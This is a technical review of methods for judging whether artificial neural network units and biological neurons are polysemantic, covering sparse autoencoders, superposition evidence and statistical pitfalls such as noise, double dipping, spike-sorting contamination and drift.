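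*Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (Gupta and Kumar, 2025) examined the 50 image patches that most activated each unit in two late stages of ResNet-50. It converted the patches to vectors with CLIP, a model trained on images and captions, and grouped the vectors into two to five clusters. Its index is high when the clusters are well separated, match the dataset's categories and have distinct names. Most high-scoring units had two or three clusters, and units in the later stage scored higher.

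Gupta and Kumar's procedure could not return one cluster, so "two or three" is close to the lowest count possible. They tested whether the separation was due to chance by comparing it with that of randomly rotated vectors, but rotation preserves the distances between vectors and therefore any clusters. The ranking of units was also unstable, with a rank correlation of only about 0.42 between the rankings based on 40 and 50 patches. They acknowledge that relying on the top patches may miss polysemanticity at moderate levels of activity.

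They also edited images by replacing the patch that most activated a unit. For ten high-scoring units, a replacement from the same cluster raised the activity, while one from the unit's other cluster lowered it. They take this as evidence that the clusters are real. But the result is odd for a polysemantic unit, because the patches in both clusters were chosen for activating it strongly.

Two such measures can give opposite results for the same models. *CBM-Bench* (2026) examines image classifiers that make their decisions through a layer of learned concepts. Every model was highly polysemantic by an entropy score, but the concepts were largely monosemantic by a score based on clustering the images. *CBM-Bench* favours the clustering score because it agrees with human judgements of the concepts. That is a reasonable way to choose a measure, but the agreement can't then serve as independent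 evidence that the measure is right.

### Probing for a named feature

A sparse probe, a linear probe limited to a few units, reverses the procedure by starting with a feature, such as "is written in French". Gurnee and colleagues applied such probes to the Pythia language models in 2023. They found many polysemantic neurons, small groups of which could identify a feature cleanly.

A probe's success with a group of neurons is weak evidence about any single neuron in the group. Huang and colleagues trained probes to detect the concept named in a neuron's explanation. A probe on that neuron alone had an F1 of 0.60, compared with 0.29 for a random neuron. A probe on 16 neurons chosen for their similar explanations reached 0.73, but a probe on 16 random neurons reached 0.69. Even a single unit that predicts a feature perfectly on the test data may also respond to something absent from those data,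 because a probe tests only the features that a researcher has thought to name.

### Selectivity as a statistic

The largest recent study of how selectivity changes with model size, by Dravid and colleagues, covers language models with up to 30 billion parameters and vision models with up to 5 billion. It focuses on "Rosetta neurons", units whose activity closely matches that of a unit in an independently trained network. Their number grew as the total number of neurons raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7, so they made up a smaller share of larger networks. A network with ten times as many neurons had about three to five times as many Rosetta neurons.

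To measure selectivity in language models, the researchers compared each neuron's output weights with the vector for every token in the vocabulary and computed the excess kurtosis of the results. Excess kurtosis is kurtosis minus 3, so it is zero for a bell curve. A high value means the neuron acts strongly on only a few tokens. The average rose with model size for Rosetta neurons and stayed near zero for the others. The excess kurtosis of the neurons' activity, measured before the activation function, diverged similarly in both language and vision models.

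A neuron can score high even if the few tokens it promotes are unrelated. One that promotes ten words for dogs gets the same score as one that promotes five words for dogs and five for clocks. Kurtosis of activity has a similar weakness, because it depends on how rarely a unit responds. A unit whose activity rises for dogs and falls for clocks, each present 1 per cent of the time, has a kurtosis of about 50. A monosemantic on-off unit whose feature is present 5 per cent of the time has a kurtosis of about 18, so it looks much less selective.

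### Models as judges

Vision models have no vocabulary to compare with, so Dravid and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to judge the units. For each unit, they gave it the 20 images that produced the highest average activity, with maps of where the unit responded in each image, and asked whether one visual feature explained them all. In larger vision models, the share of units judged monosemantic was higher among Rosetta neurons and lower among the others.

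The share judged monosemantic fell as the researchers increased the number of images shown to the judge from 2 to 50, as one would expect if weaker, unrelated responses lie further down the list. The gap between the two groups remained, however.

To test the judge, GPT-5.4, the researchers showed it ten new images, five that strongly activated the unit and five from the bottom half of its range. It classified 79 per cent of them correctly, where guessing would give 50. This is good evidence that the judge can identify what activates a unit, but weaker evidence that it can tell whether the unit is monosemantic. A judge that correctly identified "dogs or clocks" would do well on the ten images whether it then called the unit monosemantic or polysemantic. The study also compared neurons with other neurons rather than with random directions, so it supports claims about which neurons are more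 selective, but not about how many are monosemantic. Dravid and colleagues describe their measures as proxies and note that monosemanticity has no agreed operational definition.

### How broad one concept may be

All these criteria require someone to decide what counts as one concept, and that decision determines whether a unit such as the one that responds to cats and dogs is judged polysemantic. The decision may be hidden in a method's settings. Dravid and colleagues told GPT-5.4 that a shared texture or a pattern that "may not be easily nameable" still counted as one feature, which makes units more likely to be judged monosemantic. When Gupta and Kumar replaced the text model used to judge whether clusters had distinct names, the new scores correlated only weakly with the old ones (0.21).

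Liu and colleagues' method gives one Llama neuron three descriptions: the token "Rolla" (a town in Missouri), towns known for a particular institution, and the names of towns anywhere in the world. The method counts these as three concepts, but they could equally be three guesses at one concept, some broader than others.

The reasoning that ruled out sleekness can settle some of these disputes. If the cat-and-dog unit represents mammals, it should respond to horses and whales. If it does not, "mammal" is the wrong description, and a researcher can test "household pet" by checking whether the unit responds to hamsters. If every broader category tried fails in this way and only the list "cats and dogs" fits, the unit is a good candidate for polysemanticity. This conclusion is provisional, because someone may later think of a broader category that fits.

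### What "noise" means in a fixed network

A unit in a trained network normally gives the same response whenever the network receives the same input. Researchers sometimes call a unit noisy when it responds to inputs that do not fit its description, but these responses are not random. If an explanation captures half of the variance in the unit's activity, the other half is also determined by the input and remains unexplained. In a biological neuron, responses vary between repeats of the same stimulus, which limits how well any description can predict them.

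In the example with three features in two units, a researcher who knew only about the dog feature would see unit A vary on pictures without dogs. This variation would depend entirely on whether a clock or a lipstick was present, though it might look random to the researcher. An unexplained response in a network is therefore structure that nobody has described yet.

Some of a unit's unexplained response may be interference that later layers ignore, or a leftover from the random initial weights, so it does not automatically count as another concept. The choice of inputs and the judgement of annotators also introduce chance. Repeating the same input cannot reduce either source of error, so researchers have to try new inputs to get a better description.

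## Recovering features from whole layers of artificial networks

Since a rotation alone can make every unit polysemantic, evidence of superposition has to come from the joint activity of many units. Shi and colleagues describe a small case from Gurnee and colleagues' work on language models, in which single neurons in early layers responded to a particular compound word and to unrelated word sequences. For one compound, the summed activity of three neurons separated it almost perfectly from the other word combinations in the data. Gurnee and colleagues had to choose the compound in advance, and they did not try to show that the layer held more features than neurons, which would require a way to discover features nobody has named.

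### How a sparse autoencoder works

The most common method is the sparse autoencoder. Researchers first run text through a network and record one layer's activity at each token. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used 500 million tokens and a middle layer of the language model Gemma-2-2B, where each record h is a list of 2,304 numbers.

An encoder turns each record into a much longer list, z, most of whose entries are zero:

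z = ReLU(Uh + b)

Each entry of z gives the strength of one element of the dictionary. Researchers call these elements latents, to keep them distinct from the network's own features. A decoder then rebuilds the activity by adding up the latents' directions, which are the columns of a matrix D, in proportion to their strengths:

ĥ = Dz + c

The biases b and c are constants. A dictionary is overcomplete if it has more latents than the layer has dimensions. This one had 73,728 latents, or 32 for each dimension.

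Training adjusts U, D, b and c to minimise the average of

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ|zᵢ|

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error. The right-hand term penalises the total activity of the latents, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Without the penalty, an overcomplete dictionary could reconstruct the activity perfectly in countless ways, most of them useless. Some newer designs replace the penalty with a limit. TopK, for example, keeps a fixed number of the largest latent activations for each input and sets the rest to zero. After training, people or a language model describe each latent from the text that activates it.

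If an autoencoder has learned the three directions in the dog, clock and lipstick layer, its encoder works like the ReLU readout in that example, so it recovers any feature that appears alone.

It does much worse when all three features are present. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, work through this arrangement with strengths of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. The latents are 0.3, 0 and 0, so two features are lost. A better encoder could not fully fix this. The three patterns cancel when equally strong, so strengths of 0.4, 0.2 and 0 would produce the same activity. Cui and colleagues prove that a simple autoencoder fully recovers the true features only when they are extremely sparse, so that two almost never appear together. Their proof assumes that the feature directions overlap only negatively, as in this example.

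### More latents than features

The experimenter chooses the size of the dictionary, so finding 73,728 latents in a layer with 2,304 dimensions does not show that the layer has more features than dimensions. Many latents may never activate. Shi and colleagues report that only about 12 million of the 34 million latents trained on Claude 3 Sonnet were live. Live latents can also duplicate one another. The researchers who released Gemma Scope, a public collection of autoencoders, warned that 30 million latents would not establish 30 million features.

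Training can even favour a dictionary with more latents than there are features. Makelov and colleagues constructed data in 100 dimensions with two features, each a cloud of points around its own centre. A randomly constructed dictionary of 1,000 latents had a lower total of error and penalty than the best possible dictionary of two, over a wide range of penalties. Dividing one feature among several latents is called feature splitting. In the language model GPT-2 small, the same researchers found that a two-valued feature for the position of a name in a sentence was spread over at least ten latents, which responded to small, mostly separate sets of prompts with no evident theme. Splitting may sometimes reveal finer features that the network has, but a lower training error can't establish that.

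The penalty also encourages absorption, in which a latent for a general feature fails to activate on some inputs because a more specific latent already represents that feature there. Suppose "begins with S" and "is the word 'short'" have perpendicular directions. With one latent for each, the word "short" activates both at strength 1, for a penalty of 2. If the second latent's direction is instead the sum of the two, it can reconstruct the activity alone, for a penalty of 1 (or 1.41 if every direction must have length 1). The reconstruction is identical, but the "begins with S" latent no longer responds to "short".

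Chanin and colleagues found absorption in Gemma-2-2B. One latent detected words beginning with S fairly well but was inactive on "short", where a latent specific to that word was active. Removing the specific latent reduced the model's preference for the correct first letter by more than 6 on its internal scale, while removing any other latent changed it by less than 0.5. A researcher looking only at the general latent's strongest responses would have seen only S-words and missed the exception. Absorption makes the latents an unreliable inventory of features, but it is not evidence against superposition, since it can occur with two perpendicular features.

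### Comparisons with known features and random directions

The most direct test of an autoencoder uses artificial activity built from known features. Korznikov and colleagues gave each of 3,200 features a random direction in 100 dimensions, with about 20 features active at a time. They then trained autoencoders with 3,200 latents and the same average number active. They counted a feature as recovered if at least one latent's direction had a cosine similarity of 0.8 or more with the feature's direction, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular.

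When all the features were equally common, three of the four designs explained about 67 per cent of the variance in the activity but recovered almost none of the features. One of them recovered 3 out of 3,200. The fourth design, TopK, recovered 99.9 per cent. When some features were much more common than others, as is likely in real networks, all four designs explained about 71 per cent of the variance. TopK recovered 43 per cent of the features and the others 7 to 9 per cent, almost all of them common ones.

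This test was demanding because, by the K log(N/K) formula, 20 active features out of 3,200 need about 101 dimensions even before the constant multiplier, and only 100 were available. But TopK's success with equally common features shows that the directions could be found. The other designs missed them despite producing reasonably good reconstructions.

In a real network nobody knows the true features, so Korznikov and colleagues compared trained autoencoders with versions that were partly random. One version had random latent directions that never changed. Another had a fixed random encoder, so that chance largely determined what each latent responded to. In a third, the directions could move only while their cosine similarity with their random starting points stayed at 0.8 or above. Training adjusted everything else. These are the results for one design, with about 160 latents active at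 a time:

| Autoencoder | Variance explained | Concept detection | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Directions kept near random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Directions fixed at random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Concept detection measures how accurately the best single latent predicts a property such as sentiment; guessing would score 0.50. Editing measures whether moving latents from "Tokyo" to "Paris" makes the model place Paris in Japan while leaving other facts about Paris alone. The researchers also had a language model describe each latent and predict from the description which passages would activate it. These predictions were 88 per cent accurate for directions kept near their random start and 90 per cent for trained ones.

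No single control matched the trained autoencoder on every test. The limit of 0.8 is also fairly loose, since it lets a direction turn by 37 degrees, enough to reach a similarity of 0.6 with a feature perpendicular to its starting point. A limit of 0.95 allows a similarity of only about 0.31, and the editing score then fell to 0.68. The score was 0.55 when the directions could not move at all, so learned directions do contribute to editing. Shi and colleagues also cite a test by Makelov and colleagues in which fixed random directions did markedly worse than trained ones on a task that requires GPT-2 small to identify who receives an object. Still, an autoencoder can score well on several standard tests when its directions have had little chance to match the network's features.

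*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that autoencoders also find describable latents in untrained networks. One likely reason is that an untrained language model still carries information about which words it received, and words are sparse and easy to describe.

Tests of something a network must learn can distinguish a trained network from an untrained one. Shi and colleagues describe a study by Karvonen and colleagues of a model trained on records of chess games. The rules of chess supply a list of properties to look for, such as which piece stands on which square. Rebuilding the board from high-precision latents scored 0.85 for the trained model and 0.01 for an untrained one. Linear probes on the trained model scored 0.98, so the autoencoder had found real features but had missed some of the available information.

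### Repeating the training

If latents were the network's features, training a second autoencoder from a different random start, or seed, should produce the same latents. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders with 131,000 latents on the language model Llama 3 8B and found that only 30 per cent of the latents were shared between seeds. They concluded that the latents are a useful way to divide up the model's activity rather than a complete list of the features it uses.

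The figure varies greatly with the method. Shi and colleagues report that Leask and colleagues trained two autoencoders with 3,072 latents each on GPT-2 and found that 94 per cent of the latents in the first had a close match in the second. Paulo and Belrose found more agreement with the penalty described above than with TopK, even at the same level of sparsity. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) warns that similar functional behaviour does not guarantee reproducible features.

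Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, examined what distinguishes the latents that reappear across random seeds. The stable latents carried most of the information needed to reconstruct the activity and preserve the model's predictions. The unstable latents had little individual effect and responded mostly to rare details of wording. But they were more than noise, because latents from different seeds divided the same low-dimensional subspaces in different ways.

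Engels and colleagues found that some language models arrange the days of the week around a circle in a plane. An autoencoder has to cover the circle with separate directions, and there are many almost equally good ways to place them. Two autoencoders trained from different seeds could therefore recover the same plane but have no latents in common. Counting features is also harder in this case, because a researcher could describe the plane as holding seven features, one for each day, or a single two-dimensional feature.

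### Counting effective features

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, try to obtain a count that depends less on the size of the dictionary. They add up each latent's activity over many inputs and divide by the total for all latents, which gives shares pᵢ that sum to 1. They then calculate the entropy of the shares and convert it into an effective number of features, F:

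H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ,  F = eᴴ

Four latents with equal shares give F = 4. If one latent has 70 per cent of the activity and the other three have 10 per cent each, F is about 2.6. Their measure of superposition is F divided by the number of neurons, and they treat any value above 1 as superposition.

The researchers tested the measure on 100 toy models that each passed 20 features through five neurons. Values obtained from autoencoders correlated at 0.94 with values calculated from the models' weights. The measure also gave sensible results for networks that sort or reverse a sequence, tasks whose features are probably not sparse. As they compressed these networks into fewer dimensions, the ratio rose to about 1 and then stopped rising, and further compression damaged performance.

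Another experiment showed that the effective number of features measures something different from polysemanticity. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, encourages a network to spread each feature over several neurons. In small networks, it reduced the effective number of features by up to half. Bereska and colleagues suggest that the redundant copies took up room that other features could have used.

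In the small language model Pythia-70M, about 21,000 latents were active in one layer. The paper's text gives 5,600 effective features for this layer, but a figure caption gives 10,000, which is 20 times the number of neurons. Either count would be far more than one feature per neuron.

But the calculation assumes that features are single directions, that they contribute independently, and that a latent's share of the activity reflects its importance. The autoencoder's faults also affect F. With a weak penalty, F kept growing as the dictionary grew, which Bereska and colleagues attribute to splitting. If the 1,000 latents in Makelov and colleagues' example were equally active, F would be 1,000 in a space of 100 dimensions, although the data had only two features. Bereska and colleagues therefore recommend using the measure to compare networks under identical settings, not as an absolute count.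 The measure also doesn't test whether a decoder can recover each feature, so a ratio above 1 is not the same as a packing degree above 1.

### Six levels of claim

Shi and colleagues distinguish six claims that researchers make about a feature. Each needs its own kind of test:

| Level | Claim | Example of a test |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Representation | The activity carries some information about the feature | Predict from the activity whether a text is in French, and do better than guessing |
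| 2. Accessibility | A stated type of decoder recovers the feature to a stated tolerance | Check that a ReLU decoder reaches an R² of 0.9 |
| 3. Identification | The researchers have found the feature's own direction | Compare learned directions with the true ones in artificial data |
| 4. Functional substitution | The reconstruction can replace the real activity | Insert it into the network and see whether the output stays the same |
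| 5. Causal deployment | The feature affects behaviour through the claimed route | Remove or strengthen it and measure the change |
| 6. Mechanistic faithfulness | An account in terms of features describes the computation correctly | Use the account to predict the results of new interventions |

A method can succeed at one level in the table and still fail at the levels below it, and it can sometimes succeed without succeeding at the levels above. For example, Ameisen and colleagues replaced parts of a language model with a sparse substitute and added correction terms for everything it missed, so that it reproduced the original output exactly on a given prompt. In one comparison, 39 per cent of the influence they traced through the model passed through these corrections, leaving much of the computation unexplained.

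None of the six levels requires counting features, so a researcher could establish all six for a single feature in a layer with more dimensions than features. To demonstrate the strong form of superposition, researchers would need results at levels 2 and 3 for more features than the layer has dimensions.

### Changing a feature

Ablation removes a feature's contribution to the activity, and steering strengthens it or sets it to a chosen value. Both test whether the network uses the feature.

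Shi and colleagues describe a recent study by Gurnee and colleagues (2026), who calculated, for each token in a language model's vocabulary, which direction of change in a layer would most affect the model's chance of producing that token, immediately or later. They then obtained the activity pattern for a concept by asking the model about it, and separated out the part that they could rebuild from a few of these directions. With 16 directions, this part contained only 6 to 7 per cent of the pattern's variance. Yet when the researchers swapped it for the corresponding part of a second concept's pattern, the second concept appeared among the model's top five answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent when they swapped the remainder instead.

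An autoencoder trained only to minimise reconstruction error could therefore use most of its latents to represent activity that has little effect on the model's answers. However, the experiment used a company's private models, and Shi and colleagues found no replication.

Autoencoder latents have a mixed record in steering. Wu and colleagues scored methods from 0 to 2 on whether they introduced a concept while keeping the text fluent and on task. On average, autoencoder latents scored 0.165, and steering with the difference between mean activity with and without the concept scored 0.239. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored 0.894. Jørgensen and Hansen later got much better results from autoencoder latents by choosing them more carefully, so some of the poor performance came from mislabelled latents.

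Successful steering would not show that a layer uses superposition, because steering works equally well when every feature has its own perpendicular direction. Side effects on other features would be more informative. In the dog, clock and lipstick layer, for example, strengthening the dog feature lowers the readings for the other two. If researchers knew the directions of many features in a real network, they could check whether steering one feature disturbed the others in proportion to their overlap with it.

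### The case for superposition in trained networks

Successful experiments with autoencoders still leave room for doubt that a trained layer holds more features than dimensions. Researchers choose the dictionary's size, splitting can multiply latents without limit, and points on a circle in a plane can look like many separate features. Some of the activity may not be sparse, and a sparse dictionary would be the wrong tool for that part. Nobody has yet listed more features than dimensions in a middle layer of a trained language model, identified the direction of each, and shown that one decoder recovers them all.

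The theoretical argument has a gap at the same point. Klindt and colleagues argue that networks trained to classify should represent the variables behind their data linearly, and that sparse coding can then recover those variables from overlapping directions. But as Shi and colleagues note, the theorem behind the first step assumes as many dimensions as variables, which excludes the strong form of superposition.

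Sparse methods find structure that the original axes hide, which supports a favourable reading of their results. Klindt and colleagues cite a 2012 study by Murphy and colleagues in which people tried to pick out the word that did not belong with the others on a dimension of a word representation. They succeeded 46 per cent of the time with ordinary dimensions and 92 per cent with sparse ones. The chess results show that autoencoders can also find features that a network has learned.

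The best evidence on the number of features comes from the output of language models, where the vocabulary sets that number rather than the experimenter. A model typically has many more tokens than dimensions, so the directions it uses to score them have to overlap, yet it can still pick out the right token. A 2025 analysis by Liu and colleagues (not the group behind *NeuronScope*) treats each token as a feature and finds that the error of open models falls with width roughly as a toy model of superposition predicts. But picking the highest-scoring token is easier than recovering the strength of every feature, and the analysis did not measure the middle layers.

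Superposition is well established in toy models and is a strong explanation for how language models handle their vocabularies. It is the leading hypothesis for the middle layers, supported by the success of sparse methods and the large number of things a model has to represent, but we still don't know how many features those layers contain.

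## Telling a neuron with several preferences from a noisy recording

A biological neuron's highest spike counts are partly due to chance, so a list of its top stimuli is less reliable than the same list for an artificial unit. The recorded signal may also mix spikes from two cells, drift during the session, or reflect the subject's movements rather than the pictures. Any of these problems can make a neuron with one preference, or none, look polysemantic.

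### How much spike counts vary

Neuroscientists usually start from the Poisson model, in which spikes occur independently of one another. If a neuron averages μ spikes in the counting window, the probability of exactly k spikes is

P(k) = e^(−μ) μᵏ / k!

and the variance of the count equals its mean. The Fano factor is the variance of the count across repeats divided by the mean, so it is 1 for a Poisson neuron with a steady rate. For an artificial unit it is normally 0. The researchers behind *Age-related changes in behavioural and neural variability in a decision-making task* calculated it within each stimulus condition, because pooling the conditions would count a neuron's real preferences as variability.

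Real neurons depart from the Poisson model because their spikes can be more or less regular than it predicts and their underlying firing rate can change from trial to trial. Aghamohammadi, Chandrasekaran and Engel (2025), in *A doubly stochastic renewal framework for partitioning spiking variability*, separated these two effects by comparing spike counts in time windows of two lengths, assuming that the rate barely changes within a window. On their measure of irregularity, a Poisson neuron scores 1 and higher scores mean less regular firing. Monkey neurons averaged 1.22 in the visual area V4, 0.68 in an association area of the parietal cortex and 0.51 in an area that prepares movements. Individual V4 neurons ranged from almost perfectly regular to above 2.

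Goris, Movshon and Simoncelli proposed in 2014 that a fluctuating gain multiplies a neuron's firing rate. If the gain averages 1 and has variance v, a neuron with mean spike count μ has a spike count variance of μ + vμ² and a Fano factor of 1 + vμ. Counts therefore vary most for the stimuli that drive the neuron hardest. They found that the gain fluctuates over minutes and that neurons share much of the fluctuation. Not every neuron fits the formula, and *Dethroning the Fano factor* proposes a more flexible family of models for those that don't.

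Variability also depends on the stimulus. Nurminen, Bijanzadeh and Angelucci (2026), in *Size tuning of neural response variability in laminar circuits*, showed striped patterns of different sizes to anaesthetised macaques. In the upper layers of the primary visual cortex, the Fano factor of multi-unit activity fell by a median of 34 per cent when the pattern just filled the region of the visual field to which the cells respond. The largest pattern raised it again by 17 per cent. An experimenter therefore can't assume that noise measured with one set of stimuli is the same for others.

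### One thousand pictures, shown once

Suppose a Poisson neuron has no preferences and averages 2 spikes for every picture. The probability of 6 or more spikes is 0.0166, so if an experimenter shows it 1,000 pictures once each, about 17 will produce at least three times the average response. If the pictures come equally from 100 categories, those 17 will typically span about 16 categories. They will look like a list of unrelated preferences, and a method that scores polysemanticity by the variety of the top stimuli will give this neuron a high score. If gain fluctuations raise the Fano factor to 1.5, about 42 pictures will reach 6 spikes, assuming that the gain follows a gamma distribution.

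When the experimenter shows the 17 pictures again, they will average 2 spikes, like all the others. Combining the two showings still overestimates the response. The 17 pictures averaged 6.4 spikes the first time because the experimenter chose them for their high counts, so the combined average is 4.2, about twice the true value. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* calls using the same data to select cases and to test them circular analysis, or "double dipping".

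Another neuron might average 6 spikes for pictures of dogs or clocks and 2 for everything else. The 1,000 pictures include 10 of dogs and 10 of clocks.

| Expected result | Untuned neuron | Dog-and-clock neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures with 6 or more spikes | 17 | 27 |
| Dogs and clocks among them | Almost none | 11 |
| Their average count, first showing | 6.4 | 6.9 |
| Their average count, second showing | 2.0 | 3.6 |

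Even for the dog-and-clock neuron, most of the top pictures are there by chance, and 9 of the 20 dogs and clocks are missing. Someone describing the neuron's preferences from these pictures would list two real ones and a dozen or so that don't exist.

Showing each picture ten more times separates the dogs and clocks from the ordinary pictures almost perfectly. Only about 1 in 19,000 of the ordinary pictures will average 4 spikes or more, compared with 99.7 per cent of the dogs and clocks. This takes 10,000 presentations, or nearly three hours at one per second, but repeating only the top 27 pictures and ignoring their original counts saves most of that time. This shortcut misses the dogs and clocks outside the top 27, but it still reveals both preferences because the list includes several pictures of each.

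Showing different pictures of the same thing can partly replace repeating each picture. An experimenter who suspected in advance that the neuron responds to dogs could add up its spikes across the 10 dog pictures and find about 60, where an untuned neuron would give 20. This is strong evidence even though each picture appeared only once. The method doesn't work if the experimenter chooses the category after seeing which pictures drew the most spikes, or is looking for a preference that fits no familiar category.

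### Reliability and its ceiling

*Disentangling signal and noise in neural responses through generative modeling* (Kay, Prince and colleagues, 2024) defines the signal in a neuron's response to a stimulus as the average response it would give over many repeats, and the noise as the rest. A common test for signal is split-half reliability. The experimenter divides the repeats of each stimulus into two groups, averages each group, and correlates the two sets of averages across stimuli.

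For the dog-and-clock neuron, the signal varies little because 98 per cent of the pictures have the same average response. Its variance is 0.02 × 0.98 × 4², or about 0.31, while the noise variance in a single showing is about 2.08. The expected correlation between two single showings is the signal's share of the total variance, 0.31/2.39, or 0.13. With 1,000 pictures, chance correlations are typically only about 0.03 in size, so two showings are enough to establish that the neuron prefers something. Identifying which pictures it prefers takes more showings. With ten showings divided into two groups of five, the expected correlation between the group averages rises to 0.43.

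Reliability doesn't indicate how many preferences a neuron has. A neuron that responded to 20 dog pictures and no clocks could be just as reliable as one that responded to a mix of 20 dog and clock pictures. One strong preference can also produce a good overall score, so each supposed preference should be tested separately, on repeated presentations that weren't used to find it.

Even a perfect account of the dog-and-clock neuron would explain only 13 per cent of the variance in its responses to single showings, a limit called the noise ceiling. *Estimating receptive fields of simple and complex cells in early visual cortex* estimates the noise ceiling by using the response on each of 20 repeats to predict the average of the other 19. A model's accuracy can then be compared with what the neuron's own variability allows. Pospisil and Bair (2021) point out in *The unbiased estimation of the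 fraction of variance explained by a model* that, without such a comparison, a model that captures a neuron's preferences perfectly can appear to perform poorly. They also warn that some widely used corrections substantially overestimate the fit.

When one preference explains a neuron's responses poorly, researchers may look for others. If "dogs" explains 6 per cent of the variance in the responses, the rest might come from a preference for clocks, from noise, or from both. An estimate of the noise ceiling, the most variance that any model could explain, shows how much of the rest is noise.

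True repeats are hardest to obtain with stories. *Shared functional specialization in transformer-based language models and the human brain* describes them as effectively impossible, because hearing a story a second time doesn't engage the same mental processes as hearing it the first time. The researchers instead estimated a ceiling from the similarity between listeners' brain responses. That doesn't work for single neurons, because no two people share a neuron. A word like "dog" may recur within a story, but always in a new sentence, so a difference between two responses could be due to noise or context.

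### Shuffled data and many tests

A shuffled control estimates how strong a pattern chance alone would produce. The experimenter randomly reassigns the neuron's responses to stimuli and repeats the whole analysis, thousands of times. Each repetition must include selecting the top stimuli again. If a researcher clusters the top 17 pictures from the real data and finds five groups, they should compare that with the number of groups among the top 17 in shuffled data. For the untuned neuron, the two numbers will be about the same.

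*The functional organization of excitatory synaptic input to place cells* uses shuffled data to test neurons that fire at particular positions on a track. The researchers divided the track into 80 positions and counted a position as significant if the cell's activity there exceeded the activity in at least 9,500 of 10,000 shuffles. About 4 of the 80 positions would pass by chance alone, so they also required at least five significant positions in a row and a response on more than a third of the animal's passes. By these rules, 20 cells had one preferred place and 3 had two or more. Each place had to satisfy the rules separately, and any neuron's second preference should meet the same standard.

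Pictures have no natural order, so an experimenter can't require five in a row and must correct for the number of tests another way. For the untuned neuron, 6 spikes is significant at the 5 per cent level for any one picture, yet 17 pictures reach that count. The simplest correction is to divide the 5 per cent level by the number of pictures. With 1,000 pictures, this raises the threshold to 10 spikes, and the untuned neuron produces a false preference in only about one session in twenty.

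### Two cells in one signal

None of these controls helps if the signal comes from two cells, because the mixture responds reliably to the preferences of both. Suppose one cell prefers dogs and its neighbour prefers clocks, and each averages 6 spikes for its preferred subject and 2 for anything else. If spike sorting wrongly assigns a quarter of the clock cell's spikes to the dog cell, the resulting unit averages 6.5 spikes for dogs, 3.5 for clocks and 2.5 for everything else. Only a fifth of those 2.5 spikes come from the clock cell, but with enough repeats the response to clocks will be as certain as the response to dogs.

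Contamination of that size is common. Vincent and Economo (2024), in *Assessing Cross-Contamination in Spike-Sorted Electrophysiology Data*, estimated the share of misassigned spikes in 12 public datasets of mouse recordings. Across the datasets, the median share per unit ranged from 3.1 to 50 per cent, and the average from 12.5 to 44.3 per cent. Some datasets may include units that the original researchers would have discarded before analysis, so contamination in published results could be lower.

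Their estimate relies on the refractory period, a pause of about 2.5 milliseconds after each spike during which a neuron can't fire again. Two spikes closer together than that must come from different cells. If one cell contributes a spikes per second and another contributes b, and they fire independently, such violations occur at a rate of 2τab per second, where τ is the refractory period. Writing f for the unit's total rate and v for violations as a share of all spikes, the foreign share is

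½ (1 − √(1 − 2v/(τf)))

Experimenters often accept a unit as a single cell if v is below a fixed limit, such as 0.5 per cent. By this formula, a v of 0.5 per cent means that about 5 per cent of the spikes are foreign in a unit that fires 20 times per second, but that half are foreign in a unit that fires 4 times per second. Vincent and Economo conclude that a fixed limit is a poor test for any single unit. Measuring the contamination directly isn't always practical either, because a reasonably precise estimate for a cell that fires once or twice per second requires hundreds of minutes of recording.

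Experts can also mistake several neurons for one. In a simulation described in *How many neurons can we see with current spike sorting algorithms?*, the operator identified a cluster as one neuron when it contained three. Yan and Hayden report that they sorted their hippocampal neurons' spikes by hand and had at least one other lab member check the result. This guards against individual carelessness, but several people can still attribute similar spikes from different cells to one neuron.

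A false preference of this kind should be weaker than the main preference, as in the dog-and-clock example, and should match the preference of another cell near the same electrode. It should also fade as the experimenter restricts the analysis to better-isolated units. Shared noise is another warning sign, since *Five key factors determining pairwise correlations in visual cortex* reports that poorly isolated units have more strongly correlated trial-to-trial variability, probably because they pick up the same stray spikes.

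Calcium imaging shows where each cell is, but it can also mix signals from different sources. Light from the neuropil, the dense mesh of fibres around the cell bodies, leaks into the measurement of each cell. Experimenters correct for this by measuring the brightness of a ring around the cell and subtracting a fraction r of it. *Study of neurovascular coupling by using mesoscopic and microscopic imaging* uses r = 0.7. *Relationship between simultaneously recorded spiking activity and fluorescence signal* used electrical recordings from the same cells to check which value of r worked best. The best value averaged 0.82 across 20 neurons with one fast indicator.

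If the right value is 0.82, subtracting 0.7 of the surrounding brightness leaves about 12 per cent of it in the cell's signal. That brightness comes from many cells, so the cell will seem to respond weakly to whatever excites its neighbourhood. Subtracting too much can remove a real response that the cell shares with its neighbours. The right value depends on the microscope and the indicator, so a claimed second preference should still appear across a range of plausible values.

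### Drift

A neuron's measured firing rate often changes slowly over a session. The cell's excitability may change, or the electrode may move relative to the tissue. Anything else in the experiment that changes slowly will then tend to correlate with the measured rate, even if the two are unrelated.

*Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered* (Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein, 2018) measured how often a standard test finds a preference in neurons that have none. Many studies had reported neurons in the striatum, a structure deep in the brain, whose firing followed the value of an action, meaning the reward the animal expects from it. Values change slowly as the animal learns. The paper simulated neurons whose firing rates wandered at random and tested them against values from an unrelated learning task. Just under 10 per cent should have passed by chance, but 42 per cent did, the same share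 as for simulated neurons that really did follow value.

Real neurons with no possible link to the task gave similar results. The test was passed by 36 per cent of 89 neurons from a monkey's motor cortex and 23 per cent of 39 from the auditory cortex of anaesthetised rats. Doubling the length of the simulated task didn't reduce the error rate. With more trials, a weaker correlation is enough to pass the test. That lower threshold assumes that the trials are independent, and drift violates this assumption however long the session is.

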